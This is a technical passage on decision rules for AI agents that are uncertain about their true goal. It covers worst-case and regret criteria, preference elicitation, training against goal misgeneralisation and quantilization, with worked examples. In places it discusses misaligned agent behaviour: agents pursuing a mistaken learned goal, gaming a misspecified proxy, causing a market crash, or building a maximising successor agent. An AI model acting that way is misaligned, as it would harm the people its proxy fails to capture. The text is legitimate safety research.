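The main complaint about preference robust optimisation is that it becomes overcautious when the set of possible utility functions is large. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) addresses this by improving the elicitation questions and modifying the worst-case rule. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) extends the approach to people who distort probabilities as well as values, so the set has to cover functions for both.

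Chen and colleagues assume that the true function is in the starting set, stays fixed during the questioning and describes someone who follows expected utility theory. They also consider only money, whereas outcomes for a robot differ in many ways, and answers about one kind of outcome may give no information about another. If the Lavaland designer had answered a thousand questions about dirt and grass, the set would still contain functions that give lava the lowest utility the starting assumptions permit. A maximin robot would then avoid lava where it could, along with everything else the questions had not covered.

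### Sets of prior distributions

Designers often know more than a bare list expresses. They may be confident that u₁ is more likely than u₂ but unable to say how much more. Gamma-minimax handles this case. The designers specify a set Γ of prior distributions over the candidates, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

min Σᵢ wᵢ E_p[Vᵢ], over all priors w in Γ.

*Γ-Minimax* (Vidakovic, 2000) places the rule between the Bayesian approach, where Γ contains a single prior, and the minimax approach, where Γ contains every prior.

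When the agent will learn nothing more before it acts, Gamma-minimax is itself a maximin rule over utility functions. Averaging over a prior w is the same as using its mean utility function V̄_w, so

min over w in Γ of Σᵢ wᵢ E_p[Vᵢ] = min over w in Γ of E_p[V̄_w],

and the agent is guarding against the worst of the mean utility functions that Γ allows. For the three actions, a prior that gives u₁ weight w has the mean utilities (10w, 10(1 − w), 4). If the designers put w between 0.6 and 0.9, action 1 is best, with a guarantee of 6. If they widen the range to run from 0.4 to 0.9, action 1 guarantees only 4, and the even mix is best with a guarantee of 5. The policy changes when the range comes to include 0.5, the least favourable prior.

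If the agent expects to see evidence before it acts, the designers have to decide when the adversary picks the prior. Watson and Holmes distinguish ordinary Gamma-minimax, which evaluates a whole plan for responding to the data before they arrive, from a conditional version that takes the worst case afterward. The two can recommend different actions, which leads to inconsistency in repeated decisions.

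### Contaminating the prior

One simple way to choose Γ is to start with a best guess and allow for some error. In the ε-contamination model, which James Berger and Mark Berliner studied in the 1980s, Γ contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε)π + εq,

where π is the stated prior, ε is the designers' doubt about it and q can be any prior at all. The adversary controls only q and puts it entirely on the function that is worst for the policy. The agent therefore maximises

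(1 − ε) × (average utility under π) + ε × (worst-case utility).

Suppose the designers give u₁ a probability of 0.8, and the agent takes action 1 with probability p and action 2 otherwise. Its average utility is 8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p. If p is at least 1/2, u₂ is the worse function and yields 10(1 − p). The agent maximises

(1 − ε)(2 + 6p) + 10ε(1 − p),

which changes by 6 − 16ε for each unit of p. This is positive when ε is below 0.375, so the agent always takes action 1. Above 0.375 it is negative, and the agent reduces p until it reaches the even mix. It has no reason to go further, since below 1/2 both the average and the worst case fall as p falls. Action 3 is never worth including, because its value of 4 is always below what the other two actions can achieve.

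The policy thus jumps from p = 1 to p = 1/2 once ε exceeds 0.375. The lowest weight on u₁ among the contaminated priors is 0.8(1 − ε), which equals 0.5 at ε = 0.375. A small change in the designers' doubt can therefore change the policy greatly when ε is near 0.375, even though other small changes may have no effect.

*The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1952) proposes a smoother way to combine a guess with a worst case. The rule maximises average utility under the guessed prior (in the paper's terms, it minimises average risk) while letting the worst case fall below the minimax level by at most a fixed amount. In the example, the best guarantee is 5. If the designers let it drop by d, for any d up to 5, the agent can raise p to 0.5 + d/10 and its average utility to 5 + 0.6d. With d = 1, it takes action 1 with probability 0.6, averages 5.6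 and guarantees 4. Both methods weigh the same two quantities, but designers may find it easier to state a tolerable drop in the guarantee than a degree of doubt about a prior.

Statisticians often restrict q as well. Watson and Holmes mention that a common choice is to allow only distributions with a single peak, so that the adversary cannot put all the contamination on one extreme possibility.

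Contaminating the utility function itself is quite different. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and the true function is (1 − ε)U + εW, where W can be any function with values between 0 and 1. The adversary does most harm by setting W to 0 everywhere, so the guarantee of a policy is

G(p) = (1 − ε) E_p[U].

Every guarantee shrinks by the same factor, so the agent still maximises its proxy, as it would with no contamination. With ε = 0.1, an action rated 1 guarantees 0.9 and an action rated 0.5 guarantees 0.45. The same holds for a set of candidates if the adversary can contaminate each one in this way. No policy is safer than another, because the adversary can lower the value of every action at once. A limit on average hidden loss under a reference distribution does change the policy, because harming one action then leaves the adversary less able to harm others. Contamination can also affect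 the agent's choice when it minimises regret.

### Limiting how far a prior can shift

Contamination can be a harsh test, since the adversary may move weight ε onto a candidate that the designers consider almost impossible. A density-ratio class limits the adversary by letting the designers put a lower bound, an upper bound, or both on the ratio wᵢ/πᵢ, where w is a permitted prior and π is the stated prior. Both are priors over utility functions, so the ratio does not involve the agent's policy or the reference distribution D.

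A floor of 1 − ε gives exactly the contamination model, because the adversary can then distribute the remaining weight ε however it likes. A ceiling of 1/α, for some α between 0 and 1, gives

min Σᵢ wᵢ E_p[Vᵢ], over all priors w with wᵢ ≤ πᵢ/α.

The adversary finds the worst prior by ranking the candidates from worst to best for the policy. It raises the worst candidate's probability to its ceiling, then the next worst's, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the worst fraction α of the stated prior, with every probability in that fraction multiplied by 1/α. The minimum is therefore the policy's average utility over the worst fraction α of cases, which is called the conditional value at risk. It equals the ordinary average when α = 1, and the worst case when α is no larger than the prior probability of the worst candidate.

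With the prior of 0.8 on u₁ and α = 0.5, the adversary can at most double the weight on u₂, from 0.2 to 0.4. Action 1 is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and is still the best choice. At α = 0.4 the adversary can raise the weight on u₂ to 0.5, and for any smaller α the agent switches to the even mix.

The two models treat unlikely candidates differently. Suppose an action has utility −1,000 under a candidate with prior probability 0.001 and utility 10 under all the others. Its average utility is 8.99. With a density-ratio ceiling of 10 (α = 0.1), the adversary can raise the bad candidate's weight to 0.01, and the action is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1. With contamination at ε = 0.1, it is worth about −91.9. The ceiling thus gives the stated prior much more influence. But it cannot protect the agent against a candidate whose prior probability is zero, because any multiple of zero is zero.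 Contamination can protect against such a candidate if it is on the list.

Value at risk, an older measure in finance, is the utility that a policy reaches or exceeds with probability 1 − α. In the same example with α = 0.1, it is 10, because the disaster falls in the worst 10% of cases, which value at risk leaves out. Conditional value at risk depends on how bad the disaster is.

Watson and Holmes also describe a method from economics and control theory in which Γ contains every prior within a fixed KL divergence of the stated one. If the stated prior puts 0.8 on u₁, the agent switches to the even mix once the permitted divergence exceeds about 0.22, the distance from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5). In this small example, the three models differ only in how they measure the distance to the least favourable prior.

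### The charge of excessive pessimism

Worst-case rules can let one implausible candidate determine the agent's choice. If we add a function u₃ = (−100, −100, 0) to the original pair, action 3 guarantees 0 and every other policy has a negative guarantee, so the agent takes action 3. It would do this even if the designers thought u₃ had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. An agent that averaged over the candidates using that prior would lower its estimates of actions 1 and 2 by about 0.01. Hansen and Sargent warn that attending only to bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions, but they warn just as firmly against relying only on best guesses.

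One answer is that the designers control the agent's caution through what they put in the set, as they do with a budget. If a set contains the true utility function with probability at least 95%, the agent's expected utility is at least its guarantee with the same probability, and u₃ can be left out. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for an agent that predicts an unknown fact, such as a patient's diagnosis, and wants the highest utility it can secure with probability 1 − α. Such an agent loses nothing by first forming a suitable set of possible answers and then choosing the action with the best worst case over that set, so for these agents the maximin rule is the best way to meet a stated tolerance for risk. In the paper's experiments on medical diagnosis and recommendation, this method gave more utility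 than existing methods at the same level of safety.

The result applies only partly to uncertain goals. Kiyani and colleagues build their sets from past cases in which the right answer is known, but designers can rarely observe a true utility function, so a claim of 95% coverage would usually rest on judgement. The guarantee also doesn't cover the remaining 5% of cases, so leaving out u₃ is reasonable only if a loss of 100 is tolerable at that probability.

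Pessimism also decides only the comparisons that the evidence leaves open, although with a large set these may be most of them. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes two rankings. In the first, one option is objectively better than another if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. When the priors disagree, the decision-maker still has to choose, and the second ranking compares the options by their lowest expected utility. It never contradicts the first, since an option that does at least as well under every prior also has at least as high a minimum. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive their rule similarly, from someone who takes the sure outcome unless all the utility functions favour the lottery.

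Neither reply helps when a plausible candidate gives every action a low utility. Suppose u₃ is (−50.01, −50.01, −50) and the designers consider it as likely as the other two. Every policy now does worst under u₃, so the agent considers only u₃ and takes action 3. Compared with the even mix, this gains 0.01 if u₃ is right and loses 1 if u₁ or u₂ is right. The agent's choice makes little difference under u₃, but the rule still gives u₃ priority because its utilities are the lowest.

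## Minimising the largest regret

An agent can avoid giving priority to candidates such as u₃ = (−50.01, −50.01, −50) by looking at how much utility its choice loses under each one. The regret of a policy p under a candidate V is its shortfall from the best the agent could have done if V is correct:

R(p, V) = max V(a) − E_p[V], where the maximum is over all actions a.

The minimax-regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret across the candidate utility functions is smallest. Savage described the rule in 1951, and *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) credits it to him and Jürg Niehans. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) notes that the rule was applied to uncertain utility functions only much later.

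With u₁ = (10, 0, 4) and u₂ = (0, 10, 4) as before, the regrets are:

| Candidate | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Even mix of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| u₂ | 10 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| u₃ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The average regret under u₁ and u₂ is 5 for action 1, 5 for action 2, and 6 for action 3, so no policy has a largest regret below 5. The agent therefore tosses a coin between actions 1 and 2, as it would if u₃ were not in the set.

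Adding a constant to a candidate raises the best achievable utility and the policy's utility by the same amount, so regret stays the same. Adding 10 to every value of u₂ changed the maximin agent's choice, but an agent that minimises its largest regret still tosses the coin. In effect, this agent applies the maximin rule after shifting each candidate so that the candidate's best action is worth 0.

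The rule still depends on scale. Multiplying u₂ by 10 multiplies its regrets by 10, and the best policy then takes action 2 with probability 10/11. Scaling u₂ up therefore increases its influence, the opposite of its effect under the maximin rule.

The rule also doesn't protect against an implausible candidate under which the choice matters a great deal. If u₃ is (−100, −100, 0), actions 1 and 2 each have a regret of 100 under it, and the best policy under the rule takes action 3 about 94% of the time, however unlikely the designers think u₃ is. For sets of priors, Halpern and Leung address this by multiplying the expected regret under each prior by a weight between 0 and 1, which reflects how well that prior has predicted the evidence so far. If a prior that assigns probability 1 to u₃ has a weight of 0.0001, the coin toss between actions 1 and 2 has a weighted regret of only 0.01 under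 that prior, and it is the best policy again. With a single prior, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected utility.

### Deciding what to ask

If a policy's largest regret is 2, no other policy can beat it by more than 2, whichever candidate utility function is right. The largest regret therefore limits how much the user could gain from answering more questions, and a system can stop asking once that limit is low enough.

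*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) builds a method on this idea for software that recommends decisions to users whose preferences it knows only roughly. In a small example, a household robot can put a stray object in a drawer, on a shelf or in a box. The owner's earlier answers place the utility of the drawer between 4 and 6, the shelf between 0 and 9, and the box between 1 and 3.

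The system alternates between two calculations. It first finds the policy that minimises the largest regret over a short list of utility functions. It then finds the function, among all those the bounds allow, under which this policy has the most regret, and adds it to the list.

Suppose the robot starts by always using the drawer. The worst allowed function assigns 4 to the drawer and 9 to the shelf, for a regret of 5. The shelf is best under that function alone, but if the robot always uses the shelf, the adversary can choose a function that assigns 6 to the drawer and 0 to the shelf, for a regret of 6. With both functions on the list, the best policy uses the drawer with probability 6/11 and the shelf with probability 5/11. Its regret is about 2.7 under either function. No allowed function gives this policy a larger regret, so the calculation ends.

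The system next chooses a question. Under Boutilier and colleagues' simplest strategy, it asks about the outcome with the widest range and halves that range. Under another strategy, which they call "current solution", it considers only outcomes that matter to the policy just found or to the adversary's best alternative. Here the system asks the same question under both strategies, whether the shelf is worth at least 4.5. If the owner says yes, the largest regret falls to about 1.2, and if the owner says no, to about 0.5. But if the box could be worth anything from −20 to 3, the system would ask about the box under the simplest strategy, even though the box can never be better than the drawer. Boutilier and colleagues found that the simplest strategy has the best theoretical guarantees but that "current solution" works much better in practice.

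*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) extended the method to agents that make a series of choices. In a Markov decision process, the agent moves through states, chooses an action in each, and collects a reward that depends on the state and the action. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so the same alternating calculation works. To choose a question, the system multiplies the width of each uncertain reward's range by the higher of its frequencies under the agent's and the adversary's policies. It picks the reward with the largest product and asks whether that reward is at least the midpoint of its range.

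They tested this on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, which gives 50 unknown rewards. On average, the system found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions. By then, the ranges of the rewards still added up to 67.8% of their original total, so most of the uncertainty about the rewards remained. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, with 900 combinations of state and action, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. These questions covered 12% of the combinations, compared with 68% when the system used the maximin rule to choose both policies and questions.

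The simulated users answered every question correctly, which real people would not. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because finding the worst reward function exactly requires finding the best policy for it. Regan and Boutilier could do this only for small problems, but an approximation kept the average error in the minimax regret well under 10%. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, reduce the computation by considering only policies that are optimal for some allowed reward function. A small subset of these policies gives very close approximations.

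### Regret when the proxy is contaminated

Contaminating the utility function did not affect the agent's choice under the maximin rule, but it can when the agent minimises regret. The true utility function is again V = (1 − ε)U + εW, with every value of W between 0 and 1. Suppose ε = 0.2 and there are two actions, with proxy utilities of 0.8 and 0.7.

If the agent always takes action 1, the adversary sets W to 0 for action 1 and to 1 for action 2. The true utilities of the two actions are then 0.64 and 0.76, so the regret is 0.12. If the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.7, the same W gives a regret of 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084. The adversary could instead set W to 1 for action 1 and to 0 for action 2, making the true utilities 0.84 and 0.56. The agent then loses 0.28 when it takes action 2, which it does with probability 0.3, so the regret is 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.084. Randomising therefore reduces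 the largest regret from 0.12 to 0.084.

For the general rule, let δ = (1 − ε)(U(1) − U(2)), where action 1 has the higher proxy utility, and let p be the probability of taking it. The adversary can make action 2 better by at most ε − δ, or action 1 better by at most ε + δ. The largest regret is therefore the greater of

p(ε − δ) and (1 − p)(ε + δ).

If δ is at least ε, the adversary cannot make action 2 better, and the agent should always take action 1. If δ is less than ε, the first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the greater of the two is smallest where they are equal:

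p(ε − δ) = (1 − p)(ε + δ), which gives p = 1/2 + δ/(2ε).

In the example, δ = 0.08, so p = 0.5 + 0.08/0.4 = 0.7. The agent starts to randomise when ε exceeds about 0.09. At ε = 0.5, it takes action 1 with probability 0.55. The probability changes gradually, without the jump that a contaminated prior produced.

Randomising here reduces the agent's guarantee from 0.64 to 0.616, because the maximin policy is still to take action 1 every time. Designers who care most about the lowest utility the agent might achieve have no reason to randomise. The mix makes sense only for designers who mind missing a better action as much as getting a bad result.

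### Regret as a training objective

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses regret to prevent a different kind of error. In goal misgeneralisation, the designers reward the agent correctly, but it learns another goal that leads to much the same behaviour during training. For example, a mouse that nearly always finds cheese in the top-left corner of a maze may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. Here the adversary chooses the maze instead of the utility function, and the mouse's regret is how much less reward it gets than the best policy for that maze would.

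Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes and somewhere else in the other 1%, and reaching it is worth 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce such a mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if situations where the right and wrong goals call for different actions are rare enough in training, a policy can be nearly optimal in training and still pursue the wrong goal in deployment.

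They also prove that a policy whose largest regret is within 0.01 of the minimum gets within 0.01 of the best true reward on any mix of mazes. The proof relies on the fact that the mouse can see the maze, so some policy takes the best route to the cheese in every maze. That policy has no regret in any maze, so the minimum is zero, and any policy within 0.01 of it has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze. An agent that is unsure of V usually has no such policy, because it cannot see which V is correct.

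Training on the mazes with the lowest reward would not give the same protection, because an adversary could choose mazes in which the mouse cannot reach the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. The mouse's regret in such a maze is zero, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximin training can produce the wrong goal when even the best policy does poorly in some situations.

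The experiments compared ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes with two methods that search for mazes where the agent's regret is high. One method keeps and reuses these mazes, and the other also edits them to make new ones. In the three tasks, the mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner, find cheese that was usually on a dish, or collect keys and open chests. In the corner and chest tasks, ordinary training led to the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes required different behaviour for the intended goal and the wrong one. In the dish task, ordinary training succeeded with 1% of such mazes. Both regret-based methods succeeded in the corner task at 1%. When the editing method could compute regret exactly, it succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 1 maze in 100,000.

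An agent's designers seldom know the best achievable reward, so they have to estimate regret. A simple estimate compares the agent's current reward with the highest it has achieved in the same maze. In the chest task, the agent seldom did well by chance in the mazes that mattered, so this estimate was too low and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. The methods also failed when they had no way to find or create mazes that separated the goals.

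Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the situations that separate the two goals, though they acknowledge that it may be wrong there in practice. Their method can therefore help an agent learn the goal its designers rewarded, but it cannot correct an error in the reward. If U omits something V includes, this training could make the agent pursue U more consistently.

### When an extra option changes the choice

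In an example from Halpern and Leung, a delivery robot has dropped 1,000 cupcakes and broken either one or ten. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, for a utility of 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are, or go back for new cupcakes, for a utility of 0. It can also open the container and check, for a utility of 5,001 or −4,999 respectively. Under minimax regret the robot checks, because the largest regret from checking is 4,999, compared with 10,000 for each of the other actions. The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can reverse the agent's preference between two others.

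Now suppose the robot has another option, worth 20,000 if one cupcake is broken and −20,000 if ten are. The largest regret of continuing is still 10,000, but the largest regret of checking rises to 14,999. The robot now prefers continuing to checking, although the payoffs of both actions are the same as before.

An option can affect the agent's choice even if the agent never takes it. Suppose the earlier example with u₁ and u₂ had a fourth action, worth 14 under u₁ and −100 under u₂. The best achievable utility under u₁ would rise from 10 to 14, adding 4 to the regret of every existing action under u₁. The policy that minimises the largest regret would never take action 4, but it would take action 1 with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. A maximin agent would still take action 1 with probability 0.5.

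The economist Jörg Stoye has shown which axioms an agent can satisfy by accepting this dependence on its options. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) restates his axioms for minimax regret. Several, including uncertainty aversion, are the same as Gilboa and Schmeidler's. The axioms also require the agent to treat no state of the world as more likely than another. When options give the same result in every state, the agent must rank them the same way whatever else is available.

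Another axiom is a version of independence. If there is a 50% chance that some fixed action h will replace whatever the agent chooses, h contributes equally to the agent's utility and to the best achievable utility, so every regret is halved and the ranking stays the same. Maximin agents violate independence because mixing actions can hedge, while regret-minimising agents rank actions differently depending on which options are available. An agent that did neither, and satisfied the other standard axioms, would maximise expected utility under a single prior. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) proposes identifying ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without known probabilities, by the cases in which extra options change a person's choices.

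Stoye's remaining axiom limits this dependence. Adding an option that is not strictly best in any state cannot change the ranking of the others, because it does not raise the best achievable utility. Gulko and Leung give the example of someone deciding how to spend $10 on lottery tickets, whose choice should not depend on whether they could also burn the money. People do not always follow this axiom. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, 36% of subjects chose a good pen over $6, but 46% of another group did so when the experimenters also offered an unattractive pen. The unattractive pen would not influence an agent that minimises its largest regret.

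One can also defend the dependence itself, since the agent may learn from a new option that more is at stake under one candidate than it had realised. This defence is less convincing when the option is as dangerous as action 4, whose extra utility under u₁ is not worth pursuing. The dependence is also awkward for an AI agent that searches for its own options, because finding one extreme action could change how it chooses among ordinary ones. Designers can prevent this by measuring regret against a fixed benchmark, such as the expected utility of drawing an action from the reference distribution D, instead of against the best action the agent has found.

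## Quantilization: choosing at random among the better actions

The agent can use the reference distribution D as a source of actions as well as a benchmark for regret. It draws its actions from D and uses the proxy only to decide which part of D to draw from. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this method in 2015 and called it quantilization. If D describes what a human would do, a 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the tenth of human behaviour that the proxy rates highest.

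A discussion below the forum post *When to use quantilization* applies the idea to a school that hires teachers by their students' test scores. Some teachers get high scores by teaching to the test, and the top scorer may well be one of them. The school can instead choose at random among the candidates above a certain score. This works best if there is only a limited amount of teaching to the test in the pool.

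### Between imitating people and maximising

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilization, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. An agent that imitated a human trader would be much less likely to cause a crash, but on average it would earn no more than the trader. Taylor wanted a compromise between these two agents. A quantilizer favours strategies that the proxy rates as profitable, including some that people seldom use, but because it samples from D, it is unlikely to choose strategies that people would almost never use.

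Quantilization is a formal version of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. One objection to satisficing is that an agent could reach its target by building a second agent that maximises. MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid this if people would hardly ever hand their decisions to a maximiser. D then gives that action very little probability, so the quantilizer will rarely take it, however high its proxy utility is.

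The method has also arisen outside AI safety. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that Mishra and colleagues rediscovered it in 2017 for planning with a learned model of the world, where the proxy is the performance the model predicts for a plan. GreaterWrong's short reference entry *Quantilization*, however, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

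### The definition, including ties

We can find the policy of a q-quantilizer by going down the ranking from the highest-rated action and adding up the actions' probabilities under D. Each action a gets probability D(a)/q as long as the total is at most q. The action that takes the total past q gets the remaining probability, and all lower actions get none.

In the example with ten equally likely actions, a 0.25-quantilizer takes actions 10 and 9 with probability 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 each, and action 8 with the remaining 0.2.

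Several actions may tie for the last place. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to D, while Carey puts them in an arbitrary order. Suppose action 7 also had a proxy utility of 8. The proportional rule would give actions 8 and 7 a probability of 0.1 each, while an arbitrary order would give one of them 0.2 and the other nothing. The expected proxy utility is the same either way, and no action a gets more than D(a)/q.

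A 1-quantilizer imitates D. As q approaches zero, the agent comes to choose the highest-rated action among those that D gives any probability.

The agent can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by drawing 1,000 actions from D, ranking them by U and picking one of the best 100 at random, so it does not need a list of every possible action. This takes a lot of computation when q is very small, because the agent must evaluate many actions to find a few in the top fraction.

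### Taylor's three results

Taylor first limits the harm a quantilizer can do. Let C be any non-negative loss, known or unknown. A q-quantilizer never takes an action with probability above D(a)/q, so

E_p[C] = Σ p(a) C(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) C(a) = E_D[C]/q.

A q-quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most 1/q times that of D. This factor is 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

The bound applies to any non-negative loss, so it also limits the probability of a disaster. Suppose C is 1 for actions that crash the market and 0 for all others, so that its average is the probability of a crash. If an action drawn from D has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, an action chosen by a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a one-in-100,000 chance.

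In the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely actions, the top-rated action had a true utility of −100. A 0.1-quantilizer draws at random from the top 100, so it takes that action one time in 100 and otherwise gets about 9.5 on average. Its expected true utility is about 8.4, compared with 4.9 for imitation and −100 for maximising.

Taylor's next result runs in the other direction. Suppose all the designers require is that the agent's average loss never exceeds 1/q times that of D, whatever the non-negative loss function may be. Any policy that meets this requirement must keep its density ratio at or below 1/q on every action. To see why, take a loss function that is 1 on a single action a and 0 everywhere else. The average loss is p(a) under the policy and D(a) under the reference distribution, so the requirement becomes

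p(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

The limit holds for every action a, so the agent can never take an action that has probability zero under D.

Taylor proposes the q-quantilizer, which has the highest expected proxy utility of any policy whose density ratio never exceeds 1/q. She argues that the agent should give the best actions as much probability as this limit allows and the rest none.

A short proof makes this exact. Let Q be the quantilizer, let s be the utility of the lowest-rated action it ever takes, and let p be any other policy within the limit. If U(a) is above s, Q(a) is as large as the limit allows, so Q(a) ≥ p(a). If U(a) is below s, Q(a) is zero, so Q(a) ≤ p(a). In every case,

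(Q(a) − p(a)) × (U(a) − s) ≥ 0.

When we sum this over all actions, the terms in s cancel because each policy's probabilities sum to 1, which leaves E_Q[U] − E_p[U] ≥ 0.

The same fact is standard in the study of financial risk. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) shows that the highest average achievable by multiplying each probability in a distribution by at most η is the average of the top 1/η of outcomes. Conditional value at risk uses the same calculation, but with an adversary that moves probability towards the worst cases instead of a quantilizer that moves it towards the actions it rates best.

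### Quantilization as a minimax rule

These results start from a limit on how much worse than D the agent may be. In 2016 Taylor reached the same policy from a limit on how wrong the proxy may be. She treated U as an estimate of V that is accurate on average under D:

E_D[|U − V|] ≤ k.

The adversary gains nothing by setting V above U, so the problem is again to maximise the guarantee G(p) against non-negative hidden losses with a budget of k.

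Carey explains such a budget in terms of teaching. A teacher may leave some requirements out of the instructions only if the demonstrations show them. *When to use quantilization*, also by Carey, adds that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but should mention the mistakes they often make themselves.

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, described the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent picks p, the adversary picks a non-negative C that averages at most 1 under D, and the agent receives E_p[U − kC]. This is Taylor's problem with the hidden loss measured in units of k. In Kosoy's version, k is the average amount by which U overrates actions under D, counting underrated actions as zero. Designers therefore need to limit only the overrating. If V is higher than U for some action, the agent can only do better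 than its guarantee.

To solve the game, consider what the adversary gets for its budget. A hidden loss of c on action a uses D(a) × c of the budget and costs the agent p(a) × c in expected utility. Each unit of budget spent on that action therefore does p(a)/D(a) units of damage. The adversary does most damage by putting the whole budget on the action with the highest density ratio, which gives

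G(p) = E_p[U] − k × max p(a)/D(a),

where the maximum is over all actions. If the agent might take an action that D gives no probability, the adversary can attach an unlimited loss to it without using any budget, and the guarantee is minus infinity.

A product of this kind also appears in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026), which considers a language model trained against a cheap automated judge. Experts first label some outputs, and the developers use the labels to correct the judge before training the model. The paper bounds how far the result falls short of training on the true reward. The bound is proportional to the variance of the judge's remaining error on the distribution of labelled outputs, multiplied by the largest density ratio between the models that could result and that distribution. If a trained model might give half its probability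 to an output that makes up one in 1,000 of those labelled, the ratio is at least 500. A quantilizer keeps the ratio low by restricting p. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead change the distribution of labelled outputs, so that experts see more of those that a trained model might come to favour.

The formula for G(p) implies that the adversary does the same damage, k/q, against every policy whose largest density ratio is 1/q. The best of these policies is therefore the one with the highest expected proxy utility, which is the q-quantilizer. This leaves only the choice of q. A smaller q raises the average proxy utility of the actions the agent draws, but it also raises the damage, k/q.

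With ten actions and k = 0.4, the adversary can distribute a total hidden loss of 4. The guarantees are:

| q | Expected proxy utility | Worst hidden loss, k/q | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (maximising) | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 1.33 | 7.67 |
| 0.4 | 8.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 1 (imitation) | 5.5 | 0.4 | 5.1 |

The best policy takes actions 8, 9 and 10 with probability 1/3 each. Values of q between those in the table do no better. For example, the 0.25-quantilizer has an expected proxy utility of 9.2 and a worst hidden loss of 1.6, so it guarantees 7.6.

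### The threshold is the guarantee

The agent can find the best q without trying every value. Let t be the number that solves

E_D[max(U − t, 0)] = k.

The left side is the average amount by which proxy utility exceeds t, counting actions below t as zero. As t rises, this average falls steadily until it reaches zero at the highest proxy utility, so the equation has exactly one solution for any positive k.

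No policy can guarantee more than t. The adversary can lower every action rated above t to exactly t and leave the others alone, so that V(a) is the smaller of U(a) and t. The average reduction under D is E_D[max(U − t, 0)], which equals the budget. No action, and therefore no mixture of actions, is then worth more than t.

A quantilizer achieves this limit. Let q be the probability that D gives to actions rated above t, and let the agent draw from those actions according to D. Its density ratio is 1/q on each of them, so its expected proxy utility is

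E_p[U] = t + E_D[max(U − t, 0)]/q = t + k/q.

The adversary can take away at most k/q, which leaves t. The threshold for choosing actions is therefore also the guarantee.

For the ten actions, suppose that only actions 8, 9 and 10 lie above t. Their excesses must add up to 4:

(10 − t) + (9 − t) + (8 − t) = 4, so t = 23/3, or about 7.67.

This is between 7 and 8, as it must be if exactly three actions are above it. Assuming that only actions 9 and 10 are above the threshold would give t = 7.5, but action 8 would then be above it too.

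*Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) gives a formula for averages over a top fraction that leads to the same answer. In the notation used here, the average proxy utility of the top fraction q under D is

the minimum over t of t + E_D[max(U − t, 0)]/q.

For any t, the formula gives a value at least as high as the true average. When t solves the threshold equation, this value is t + k/q. Subtracting the adversary's k/q leaves t, so no choice of q can guarantee more than t.

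In the example, the adversary lowers the utility of action 10 by 2.33, action 9 by 1.33 and action 8 by 0.33. Against an agent already committed to the 0.3-quantilizer, lowering action 10 alone by 4 would do just as much damage, since the agent takes each of the three actions a third of the time. But if the agent knew this in advance, it would take action 9 and get 9. Lowering all three actions to the same level leaves the agent with nothing better to switch to.

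The agent needs to mix for a similar reason. Once the top three actions are all worth 7.67, any of them would do equally well. But if the agent committed to action 8, the adversary could move the whole loss there, and the guarantee would fall to 4.

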